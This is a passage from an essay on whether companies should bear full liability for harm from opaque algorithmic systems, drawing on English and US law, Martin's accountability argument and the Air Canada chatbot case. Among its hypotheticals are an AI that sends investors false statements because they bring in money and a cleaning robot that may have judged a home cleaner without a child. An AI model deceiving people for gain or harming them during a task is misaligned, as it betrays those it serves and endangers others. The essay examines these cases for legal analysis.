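# Should companies bear full responsibility for harm done by opaque algorithmic decisions?

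## Opaque decisions and how companies already answer for decisions they delegate

Companies use software to decide, or help decide, whom they interview, which patients receive extra care, and who gets a loan and at what price. Often nobody at the company can explain why the software decided as it did. According to one argument, a company that builds or uses a system too opaque for people to oversee has taken on the responsibility those people would have had, and should pay in full when the system does harm. To judge that argument, readers need some knowledge of the rules under which companies already answer for decisions they delegate, because courts and legislatures tend to start from those rules.

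Suppose a woman applies for a post as a payroll clerk. She uploads her CV at eleven at night and is rejected by one in the morning, without anyone having opened her file. The employer licenses a screening program from a software firm. The program scored her below a cut-off, and everyone below it received the same email. She wonders whether the score reflects her age, or the two years she spent out of work with an illness. The recruiter sees only the score. The software firm treats its scoring method as a trade secret, and its own engineers may be unable to explain her score. She could complain about the recruiter, the employer, the software firm, or whichever company supplied the underlying model. Which of them could she hold accountable for the rejection?

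### Why nobody can follow the decision

A system is opaque when the people whose job is to check it cannot understand why it reached a particular decision. Secrecy, lack of expertise and technical complexity can each cause this, and they require different solutions.

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a Wisconsin criminal case, State v. Loomis. A judge had based Loomis's sentence partly on a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, and its developer would not disclose the method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, in part because the score was based on public data and Loomis's own answers and was only one of several factors in the sentence. But one justice remarked that the developers had given few answers about how COMPAS worked.

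A court can overcome secrecy by ordering a company to hand over its documents, but that may not help the payroll clerk much. Neither she nor her lawyer would understand the mass of technical material, and an expert who does may charge more than her claim is worth.

Complexity is harder to overcome, because it is an obstacle for experts too. Older programs followed rules written by programmers. In machine learning, the programmer sets a goal and supplies examples, and the program adjusts itself until it does well on them. No human could have designed the resulting code from scratch, as the US law professor Diamantis explained in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), and often nobody who reads it can understand how it works. The Law Commission's paper describes a simpler case, a US health care program that used patients' past medical spending to estimate their medical need and select them for extra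 care. Black and White patients who had spent the same amount did not necessarily have the same needs, and the program flagged proportionately fewer of the very sick Black patients. Because the program's measures were known, people could trace the bias and correct it. In a system that has developed its own measures, the same bias could go undetected for a long time.

Some commentators think all this applies a double standard, since nobody can read a manager's reasons from their neurons either. The objection has some merit, but a court can question a manager and compare the answers with emails and notes from the time. If someone asks a language model why it produced an output, the answer is another output of the same process, and the Law Commission warns against relying on it.

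### The company that builds and the company that uses

In the clerk's case, the software firm is the developer, the company that designs and builds the system, and the employer is the deployer, the company that uses it to make or shape decisions about others. A bank that writes and uses its own credit-scoring program is both.

Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission describes a healthcare provider that commissions a diagnostic tool from a contractor. The contractor adapts a foundation model, a large general-purpose system that a different company has trained, using further data that a specialist firm prepares. Another firm writes the surrounding software. The provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data may have strongly influenced how the tool behaves, though it has no contact with patients. Diamantis notes that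 harm can also arise without a misstep by any one company, when one company's program interacts unexpectedly with a second company's way of using it and a third company's hardware.

England now has a semi-official attempt to sort this out. In July 2026 Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, set out how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. They wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body under the chairmanship of a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Their statement does not bind any court, though judges will probably consult it. It ties the developer's exposure to autonomy: by the account of the law firm Pinsent Masons, the more a system can do without human input, the likelier it is that its developer will be liable. Developers of general-purpose models come off more lightly, and will not usually be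 liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

### Cause, blame and liability

Calling a company "responsible" for a decision may mean that it caused the outcome, that it deserves blame, or that a court can make it pay. Often one of these is true without the others. A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars has caused the injury but deserves no blame and probably owes nothing. A haulage firm may owe damages for its driver's crash even if the firm did everything right.

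In a harder example from the Law Commission's paper, a household robot injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it exhaustively and followed every applicable standard, and nobody can establish whether it mistook the child for rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner without a child. The makers plainly helped to cause the injury, but it is doubtful that anyone deserves blame. Philosophers call supposed cases in which nobody deserves blame "responsibility gaps". A legislature can decide who is liable for the injury without deciding who is to blame. It can also decide that nobody is liable, as the law already does for many harms that people cause one another.

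Arguments about liability are better when they separate four questions. Must the company have been at fault, or is it enough that harm occurred? Must it pay for the whole loss or only a share? Which defenses can it still raise, such as that the system acted by itself or did something no one could have foreseen? And can it shift the cost to someone else by contract?

From here on, full responsibility means liability without proof of fault, for the whole loss, with no excuse that the system acted by itself or unforeseeably. On the fourth question, a company that could use small print to stop victims from claiming at all would bear full responsibility in name only. Paying the victim and then recovering the money from a supplier under an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse, is compatible with full responsibility because it leaves the victim no worse off. Whether a company can get an indemnity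 depends on its bargaining power. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes a "squeezed middle" of companies that build applications on other companies' models and may be unable to get protection from their suppliers to match the liability they carry downstream.

### Why the program is never the defendant

A person harmed by a program's decision cannot sue the program. The law distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI counts as an object everywhere the law has ruled on its status. When an object does harm, the law either traces the harm to a person, such as a product's manufacturer or an animal's owner, or treats it as an act of God, for which nobody is liable. Even in the old American case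 United States v. 422 Casks of Wine, where the casks were the named defendant, the court was deciding who owned the wine, not whether the casks were at fault.

Companies are artificial, but the law made them persons because it was useful to contract with them and sue them. A legislature could do the same for software. The Law Commission observes that legal personality might fill gaps in liability, but it might also shield developers from liability, and a program would need its own money to pay any damages awarded against it. Alexander and colleagues think that treating some future systems as objects will increasingly strain the law. For now, any claim over a program's decision has to be brought against a person or a company.

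### The doctrines

The most familiar way to hold a company liable is through the acts of its staff. If a bakery's driver runs a red light on her round and breaks a cyclist's leg, the bakery pays. This is vicarious liability, liability for a wrong that someone else committed, which American lawyers also call respondeat superior. The bakery is liable even if it trained her well and had forbidden her to run red lights, because employees can act within the scope of their employment while disobeying orders. If she had borrowed the van on a Sunday to move her sister's furniture, she would have been outside that scope and the bakery would normally owe nothing. The usual justification is that the company controls the work and profits from it. Diamantis adds that employees seldom have the money to compensate a victim fully, that outsiders struggle to identify which employee did what, and that a company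 that pays for its employees' wrongs has a strong incentive to train and monitor them. Critics reply that the rule is too broad because it punishes companies for wayward staff and pushes them into wasteful compliance programmes.

So the company need not be at fault, but an employee must be, and a program is not an employee. According to the barrister Mandagere's summary in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the English statement therefore allows vicarious liability when an employee carelessly misuses AI, but not when the error is the AI's own.

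Now suppose the bakery has no driver and pays a courier firm to deliver its bread. If the courier runs the red light, the courier firm owes the damages and the bakery generally does not. Lawyers call this the independent-contractor exception. The bakery does not direct how the courier drives, and the courier firm is a separate business that can insure itself and include the premium in its prices. Courts do not let a company turn its employees into contractors merely by calling them that. The exception matters for software because an employer that licenses a screening program looks much more like the bakery with a courier than the bakery with a driver.

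The holder of a non-delegable duty, however, stays liable for its breach even after hiring an independent contractor to perform it. A hospital that sends its patients' scans to an outside laboratory, for example, is liable to those patients if the laboratory is careless. Employers have a non-delegable duty to provide their workers with a safe system of work, and companies that carry out dangerous operations on a highway have one to the people using it. The justification in the hospital's case is that it has undertaken to look after the patient, who did not choose the laboratory and may not know that it exists. The English statement applies this reasoning to AI. If an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool and the tool harms a patient, Mandagere reports, the trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect is the developer's fault, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken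 on. The trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

This doctrine comes closer to full responsibility than any other existing one, but it has two limits. First, only some relationships carry such a duty, and nobody has established that an employer owes one to job applicants. The second limit is less settled. English courts have usually described the duty as one to see that care is taken, which implies that a breach requires someone to have been careless. The NHS example assumes that the developer was at fault. If a tool errs even though the developer and the trust both took every reasonable precaution, it is much less clear that anyone has breached a duty.

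A company can also be liable for its own carelessness. A nursery that hires a helper without checking his references, then leaves him alone with the children, is liable if he hurts one of them, whether he is an employee or a contractor. This is ordinary negligence applied to selecting and supervising others, and it rests on the idea that people should pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. With software, Mandagere writes, a court will often need to examine which system the company deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps in selecting the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Industry guidance and expert evidence would help to set the standard. A professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

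Negligence has two weak points for a victim, and opacity makes both worse. One is that the victim must show a failure of care. If the makers of the household robot argued that the accident was unforeseeable, they would probably fail, because a court requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, and a machine moving around a small child could obviously hurt the child. They would have a better defense if they could use their test records to show that they took all reasonable precautions, because then they breached no duty and owe nothing.

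The other weak point is proving causation. The victim must usually show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, which is difficult when nobody knows why the system did what it did. English judges can read the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically when the defendant's own breach has made the evidence hard to get. The statement suggests they might do so against a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but didn't. Experts can sometimes supply the missing evidence by running experiments on the system. Mishcon de Reya adds that where several careless parties contributed to one injury, it may be enough to show that a party's conduct contributed materially to the damage. A defendant might also argue that the system acted on its own. In response, the drafters compare an autonomous system with a child, whose limited autonomy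 does not usually break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm. These suggestions are sensible, but few AI cases have reached the English courts.

Product liability is a form of strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant was careless. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a shopper's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer pays even if every worker in the factory was attentive. The rationale is that the manufacturer can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, and that a shopper could hardly prove what went wrong on a production line. In Europe the victim may also have a claim against the importer, and sometimes the supplier, when the manufacturer is out of reach. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, and many American courts will call a design defective only if a safer and practicable one was available, which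 brings the argument back towards reasonable care.

The doctrine also fits decision software badly. Diamantis points out that a lending program a bank writes for its own use is hardly a "product", because it was never for sale, and that the traditional American rule covers physical harm to people and their property. A refused borrower has suffered no such harm. The borrower also isn't a consumer of the program, since they came to the bank for a loan.

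The last doctrine concerns what a company knows. Some wrongs, including fraud, require knowledge or intent. A company has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. If a billing clerk knows that a clinic never performed the operations on an invoice, the clinic is treated as knowing it too. Otherwise a company could profit from its employees' dishonesty while pleading ignorance. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US appeals court went further and combined what different employees knew. If three employees each know one part of a legal reporting requirement, the bank is treated as knowing all of it. Few courts elsewhere have adopted this approach, and it still requires employees to know at least some of the relevant information. The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors and begins to include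 false statements, having learned that these bring in money. No employee reads the messages before they go out. It would be hard to show that the company knew the statements were false, so prosecutors would have to argue that it had recklessly taken the risk.

| | Must the company be at fault? | Whole loss or a share? | Excuses that remain | Passing the cost on by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
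| Vicarious liability | No, but an employee must have committed a wrong | Whatever the employee owes | No employee did wrong, or the employee acted outside the scope of employment | Insurance; employees can rarely reimburse |
| Independent-contractor exception | Yes; the hirer does not answer for the contractor's fault | The contractor owes what its own wrong caused | The wrong was the contractor's | Either side may promise to reimburse the other |
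| Non-delegable duty | No, but there must be a breach of the duty | The whole loss from the breach | The duty did not cover this harm; perhaps, that everyone took care | Recovery from the contractor, after paying the victim |
| Negligence in selecting and supervising | Yes | Depends on the apportionment rule | Reasonable care; unforeseeable harm; no proof of cause | Between companies, yes; against the victim, within limits |
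| Product liability | No, but the product must be defective | The whole loss, for the kinds of harm covered | No defect; not a product; purely financial loss | Along the supply chain, yes; against an injured consumer, usually no |
| Attribution of knowledge | Supplies the knowledge that another claim requires | Follows that claim | No employee knew | Follows that claim |
| Full responsibility (proposed) | No | The whole loss | None based on the system's autonomy or unpredictability | Between companies, yes; against the victim, no |

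Most of these rules don't help the payroll clerk. As far as anyone can tell, no employee did anything wrong. Her loss is financial, which rules out product liability and makes negligence hard to claim, because courts are reluctant to compensate people for lost money alone. Her best claim would probably be under anti-discrimination statutes. The Law Commission notes that an employer that relies on a biased output can discriminate unlawfully without knowing it, even if a person makes the final decision.

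### When one of the wrongdoers cannot pay

Deciding that a company is liable does not settle how much it pays. Suppose a firm rents out self-driving delivery carts. It skips a brake inspection on one cart, and the café owner who rents that cart switches off its warning sound. The cart knocks down a pedestrian who is looking at her phone, and she loses $100,000. A jury puts 10 percent of the fault on her, 30 percent on the rental firm as deployer and 60 percent on the café owner as user. The café owner is insolvent and has no insurance.

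Under either of the main rules, the pedestrian bears 10,000 dollars of the loss, which leaves 90,000 for the wrongdoers to pay. A victim's own carelessness normally reduces the award, and according to the English statement the same is expected in AI cases, for example when someone follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and avoidable. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage. The rental firm pays 30,000, the café owner's 60,000 goes unpaid, and the pedestrian is 70,000 dollars out of pocket. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole award from any one of the wrongdoers, so she collects 90,000 from the rental firm. The firm is then entitled to recover 60,000 from the café owner but will not get it.

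The jury's findings are identical in both cases. The rule determines only who bears the 60,000 dollar loss if the café owner cannot pay. Some American states divide that loss among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The rental firm would then take on three quarters of it and pay 75,000 in total, leaving the pedestrian 25,000 short. Other states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often half, so the rental firm would pay only 30,000.

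Full responsibility would also make the rental firm pay 90,000 dollars, if a victim's own carelessness still reduced her award. But the pedestrian could collect that sum even if the firm had inspected the brakes. Under joint and several liability, she can collect from the firm only because the jury found it 30 percent at fault. Had it inspected the brakes, the jury might have found it blameless, and she could have collected nothing from it.

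## The argument that building an opaque system means accepting responsibility for it

The rental firm that inspects its brakes and still has to pay is the hard case for full responsibility. Nobody could call the firm careless, so making it pay needs some other justification. For opaque software, one possible justification is that the company chose to build something nobody could check. The business ethicist Martin (2017), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, argued that if a developer designs an algorithm so that people cannot take responsibility within a decision, the developer should answer for the ethical implications of the algorithm in use. The reasoning has four premises:

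1. Every way of making decisions produces mistakes.
2. Someone has to identify those mistakes, judge which ones matter, and correct them.
3. The design of a system settles who is able to do this.
4. If the design shuts everyone else out, the task stays with the designer.

The developer of an opaque system must therefore answer for the mistakes that nobody else was in a position to catch.

A screening program makes a mistake when it rejects a good applicant or lets a bad one through. It also makes one when it reaches a defensible result for an improper reason, as a recruiter might by marking candidates down for being married. A program that learns from past decisions may pick up an improper factor without anyone having chosen it.

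The second premise is easiest to see in a factory. Before goods leave, someone checks them for flaws, decides whether any flaws are within tolerance, and sends bad items back. If a machine labels each box and ships it immediately, nobody does any of this. Judging mistakes also requires knowledge of the setting. Doctors who screen for cancer would rather raise a false alarm than miss a tumour, while criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. An employer may want to be generous about whom it interviews and strict about whom it hires. Correction matters even more when a program learns from its own results, because its wrongful rejections become training examples for later decisions.

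The third premise is mostly a fact about engineering. The developer decides whether the recruiter sees anything besides a score and whether the recruiter can reverse a rejection, and these choices are hard for a buyer to undo.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which doesn't follow from the others. If a storm keeps a doctor from reaching a village, nobody else takes on the doctor's duties. Martin gives three reasons to think developers are different. The first is that only the developer can design the system so that mistakes can be caught, much as a doctor at the scene of an accident is the only person able to help. The second is that a developer who sells to courts or employers becomes part of their decisions and takes on their norms, so a firm that refuses to explain its program shouldn't sell it to courts, where defendants have a right to due process. The third is that providing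 for human checks is part of being a good computer scientist.

The appeal to professional identity seems the weakest of these arguments. It may guide an engineer's behavior, but it gives the payroll clerk no claim against anyone. The comparison with the doctor understates the developer's responsibility, because the doctor did not cause the accident, whereas the developer created the situation in which nobody else can help. A developer that keeps its method secret is in roughly the position of a landlord who locks the boiler room, keeps the only key, and therefore has to look after the boiler.

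But suppose the landlord bricks up the boiler room, so that the landlord can't get at the boiler either. This is closer to the position of a developer whose own engineers cannot explain a score. The landlord is still responsible for bricking up the room. Much of the disagreement about Martin's argument is over whether a developer's responsibility for choosing to build an opaque system extends to everything that later goes wrong with it.

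### What users can see and what they can change

Martin classifies designs by how much they shut people out, using two dimensions. The first, "social embeddedness", is whether users can put an output in context, for instance by comparing it with similar cases or by changing an input to see how it affects the result. The second, "reflection", is whether users can revise the result.

| | Users cannot revise the result | Users can revise the result |
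|---|---|---|
| **Users can put the output in context** | They can recognise a mistake but not correct it | They can recognise and correct mistakes, and most of the responsibility passes to them |
| **Users cannot put the output in context** | The system is a black box, and the developer bears most of the responsibility | They can correct a mistake but cannot easily find one |

As things stand, the program that rejected the payroll clerk belongs in the bottom left. The recruiter sees a score, such as 41, with nothing to compare it to, and the rejection goes out before anyone can stop it. The employer won't learn about the good clerks it turned away, because they work for someone else.

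Suppose the software firm adds an override button. The recruiter can now overturn a rejection, but doesn't know which of the 600 to overturn. Suppose the firm instead shows how each score would change if one fact about the applicant were different, but the program still sends rejections automatically. The recruiter can then see that the two-year gap in the clerk's CV caused her rejection, but can't stop it. With both features, and perhaps by interviewing a few rejected applicants each month to see how good they were, the recruiter could really supervise the program. Much of the responsibility would then move to the employer.

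Martin expects that users will not find the two mixed designs useful, and does not assign responsibility for them. This omission matters because a developer could easily add an override button that nobody knows when to press, then point to it as proof that a human was in charge.

Explanations can be misused in the same way. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that the explanations programs produce after each decision are often nonsensical and give people no real control. Yet they can make the program look like an agent that deserves the blame, or make the people it judges seem to have had a say. If the clerk's rejection email told her that "more continuous experience" would have raised her score, she might well blame herself. On the grid, then, an explanation should count only if it helps someone catch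 a mistake.

The complaint about a double standard applies here too, because a human recruiter is also a black box. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people who assess loan applicants or offenders rely heavily on hunches, are often wrong about their own motives, and invent reasons afterwards. Human prejudice can also survive any amount of contrary evidence, whereas a developer can often reduce a program's bias by giving it better data. Yet a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard. They think people should have a right to an explanation, but one of the kind that people give each other. For example,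 saying that Mary is saving for a house is enough to explain why she stays in on a Saturday night.

This objection weakens the Lords committee's position more than Martin's. The grid doesn't require anyone to read a program's internal workings. A recruiter who can compare applicants, test what moved a score and reverse the result has roughly the same means of review as a manager checking a colleague's decision. If a developer provides those means, the argument no longer places most of the responsibility on the developer, even if the program's internals remain opaque.

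Machines may also warrant stricter treatment than humans. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that humans and programs are equally opaque, but replies that they are opaque in different ways. Human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same from one person to the next, so we know roughly how it goes wrong. Programs change quickly, learn from very different data and are built for different goals, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill asserts this contrast more than he demonstrates it, but it is plausible. It matters more because of scale, since a screening program can repeat the same error for every applicant at every employer that licenses it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applications they review.

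### How much the program decides, and how much the decision matters

A program that recommends cereal adverts can be completely opaque without troubling many people. Martin's threshold model accounts for this by plotting an algorithm's role in a decision against the decision's importance in society. The more important the decision, the smaller the role an algorithm can play before someone has to account for that role. Criminal sentencing is important enough that even a modest role for a secret risk score is a problem. A system can also cross the threshold while its role stays the same, as Facebook's news feed did when large numbers of people came to rely on it for news.

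Hiring decisions are also among the more important ones. In one of Martin's examples, the Red Cross turned down a woman named Catherine Taylor for a job because software had attributed damaging facts about someone else to her. The same false match came up when she applied for federal housing, but an official there doubted it and checked instead of treating the program's answer as final.

In the payroll clerk's case, the importance of the decision stays the same while the program's role can vary. If the program only sorts applications by date, it is well under the threshold. If it ranks the applicants and a recruiter still reads every file, people could reasonably disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. If it rejects everyone below a cut-off without a human looking, it is clearly over. But the model has no units, and Martin doesn't say exactly where the threshold is. A court could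 not apply the model until a legislature had listed the decisions that count as important, and perhaps the degrees of automation as well.

The threshold model also points towards a different remedy, since the natural response to a program that plays too large a role in an important decision is to reduce that role. A company that pays for each mistake while leaving the program's role unchanged meets a demand for compensation, but it does not address Martin's main concern, which is that people should be able to govern important decisions.

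### Whether anyone had enough control to be responsible

The best-known challenge to the fourth premise predates Martin's work. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, control passes from the maker to the user along with the instructions. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is. This division of responsibility doesn't work for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because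 the system had changed its own settings in use, and the building's operator did not tell it to do this. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

If Matthias is right, a developer cannot inherit responsibility for an opaque system's mistakes, because nobody has that responsibility to pass on. But he concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators if it did not properly advertise the dangers of using them. He treats this as a separate issue. For Martin it is the central one, because the developer controlled the decision to build and sell the system, even if it could not control what the system did in a particular case.

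Matthias also considers whether statistics could restore control. He thinks it doesn't help to know that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance, because this does not guarantee that a given elevator won't fail. That is true, but it seems to prove less than he needs. A developer that knows its screening program wrongly rejects about 3 percent of good applicants can't predict which ones, but it knows there will be some and chose to release the program anyway.

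The rest of his case depends on necessity. Matthias says we cannot do without learning machines, and for a vehicle on Mars he may be right. Another of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no senior pathologist, where insisting on a human check would defeat the purpose. Sorting applications for a payroll job is different, since people did it for decades. It is also debatable whether useful software has to be opaque. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, maintains that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. The less a company needed an opaque system, the easier it is to hold the company responsible for choosing one.

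Lima and colleagues describe several other attempts to close the gap. Some philosophers treat every program, however sophisticated, as a tool, and hold the people who made and used it responsible for its behaviour. Some would hold the machine itself responsible, but a machine can't suffer punishment. Others suggest that a person of sufficient standing could accept responsibility in advance, and some makers of self-driving cars have promised something like this for accidents their vehicles cause. A voluntary promise avoids the problem of control, because people can take on obligations for events they don't control, as insurers do. Martin goes further and treats building an opaque system as though it were such a promise. A developer that never promised anything will object, and the reply has to be that it would be unfair to let the developer keep the benefits of shutting people out while refusing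 the responsibility.

The gap has returned with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does, so it is hard to blame any one of them. But complete control is a very demanding standard. Dog owners and employers don't have it either, yet the law makes them pay for some of the harm that their dogs and employees do.

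Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, which is part of the trouble. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the recent debate to an older disagreement about how reactions such as resentment and gratitude relate to responsibility. An honest developer whose elevator does something bizarre may not be responsible in the sense of deserving resentment, but it plainly owes people an account of what it did and why, because it can be asked why it sold an elevator that behaves like this. Matthias doesn't seem to regard the responsibility gap as a reason to leave companies alone, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

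### The company that bought the system

Martin's argument is about developers. The payroll clerk's employer bought its program from a software firm and designed none of it, and it could say that it was shut out just as the recruiter was. The argument needs at least one more premise to apply to the employer.

The most promising addition is that the employer was the one deciding whom to hire before it bought the software, and it still is. The employer also chose to buy the software, when it could have asked the vendor how to check a score and declined if the answer was unsatisfactory. This seems right when the employer knew, or could easily have found out, that it would be unable to check the scores. It is less convincing for a small business that relied on a vendor's false assurance that its recruiters would be able to see why each applicant had failed.

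A company may try to stop being the one who decides. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their first example, which involves no computers, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face its defenders. The chair hands the question to a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition. When the defenders complain, the chair says that it was the committee's decision.

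On their definition, someone launders their agency when (1) they are morally responsible for some matter, (2) they give another person, process or thing a causal role in it, (3) they present that person, process or thing as having some reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability, (4) this obscures how much they themselves caused, and (5) as a result, they fail to give an adequate account of what happened.

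One of their cases concerns a deployer, Houston's school district, which used a program called EVAAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results and dismissed some teachers because of their ratings. Each score depended on so many others that nobody could recalculate one without recalculating them all, which would have been very expensive. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but much of that progress has causes other than the teacher, so it is a poor measure of how good an individual teacher is. The dismissed teachers were told that they were ineffective, which the scores could not show, and they had no way to learn the district's actual reasons for trusting the scores.

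In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let them aim adverts at people in a category called "Jew hater" and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. A senior executive replied that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was probably true, but they still count the reply as agency laundering because it directed attention to what the algorithm had done and away from Facebook's decision to sell adverts with so little human supervision. They also think that a company can launder its agency by appealing to the responsibility gap. Suppose a toymaker sells a robot without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler, then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have anticipated the injury. This appeal to opacity avoids the question of why the company sold the toy.

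This idea is useful, but it supports full responsibility less than it might appear to. Its first condition assumes that the company is responsible, so the idea cannot establish this. A company can also avoid laundering by being frank. Rubel and colleagues argue, for example, that the Wisconsin courts did not engage in laundering in the Loomis case, because the state's Supreme Court required judges to support any use of the scores with independent reasons and barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. If the payroll clerk's employer announced that it lets a program reject applicants because reading 600 CVs is too expensive, it would be honest about its decision. She might think the reason a bad one, and she would at least know whom to argue with, but the announcement would not compensate her.

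If both the developer and the employer can be responsible, each will be tempted to blame the other. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it in a 1996 paper as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer systems, and the 2022 paper argues that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome. In the clerk's case, one company may have trained the underlying model, the software firm may have left out any means of reversing a score, and the employer chose the cut-off. Each can accurately say that the rejection would not have happened without the others.

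Martin's reasoning gives a partial answer if we ask who made the choices that shut people out. The software firm left out the override and the employer decided that nobody would read the rejected files, so both bear some responsibility. It is less clear how responsible the company that trained the underlying model is. It may have made the scores difficult to explain, but it had no say over whether a recruiter could overrule them. The argument identifies several responsible companies but doesn't establish how much each one owes. Their payments have to add up to the loss, but moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided that way. Two people who push a car off a cliff are not each half to blame. A court or legislature therefore needs other grounds for choosing between rules such as joint and several liability and proportionate liability.

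### From answering for a decision to paying for it

Being accountable, in Martin's sense, could mean explaining a decision, apologising for it or fixing the program, none of which is the same as paying damages. The bakery pays for its driver's crash because of a rule about employers, whether or not anyone blames the bakery. Making companies fully responsible for opaque systems would require a similar rule and a reason for adopting it.

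Even if a company takes on the responsibility its excluded staff would have had, that does not make it fully responsible. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 50 good applicants, and a careful recruiter reading the same files would have caught 30 of these mistakes and missed the other 20. The company seems answerable for the 30 because it shut the recruiter out. It is hard to see why it should answer for the 20, since they would have happened anyway and a recruiter who took reasonable care would not have been at fault for them. On this argument the company inherits a duty to take care, whereas full responsibility would make it answer for all 50 mistakes.

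Opacity itself may justify going part of the way to full responsibility. Usually nobody can tell whether a particular applicant is one of the 30 or one of the 20, because the company used a system nobody can check. It seems fairer for the company to bear that uncertainty than for the applicant to. This supports requiring the company to prove that a careful person would have made the same mistake, and making it pay if it can't. A company with good records could still avoid paying, so this is a demanding form of liability for fault, and full responsibility needs a different kind of argument. Two familiar arguments for strict liability are that whoever profits from a risky activity should cover its losses, and that companies will be more careful if they have to pay, but these apply to transparent systems as much as to opaque ones.

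Some philosophers would resist even the moral part of this argument. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or harms someone, and making them is a heavy burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it might reasonably prefer to leave the choice to a machine. Danaher thinks machines can reduce the drawbacks of this kind of delegation, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the outcome. A doctor who had to answer for the machine's choice as if it were their own would still carry the burden.

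The argument has some force for ventilators but very little for payroll jobs, because turning down a qualified applicant after a program misreads her CV isn't a tragic choice. Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, as a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell observed. Even in the ventilator case, a hospital could pay the patient's family under a no-fault rule without anyone blaming the doctor. Full responsibility may be easier to defend in this form, because a company can pay without admitting that it did anything wrong.

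The moral argument's most direct legal consequence concerns contracts. Another of Nissenbaum's four barriers was the software industry's habit of denying responsibility for its products in its terms of service. Suppose the software firm's licence makes the employer solely responsible for checking every score, but the firm has designed a program that gives the employer no way to check any. The clause may still bind the employer, but on Martin's reasoning it should not change what the firm owes the payroll clerk.

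## "The software did it": Air Canada's chatbot and California's ban on the defence

A company facing a claim over an opaque system may blame its supplier or its customer, or argue that the program acted on its own. Air Canada came close to making the last argument in a dispute over two plane tickets, and California has since banned that defence.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's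 issue. The answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after many emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still did not get the refund and, without a lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

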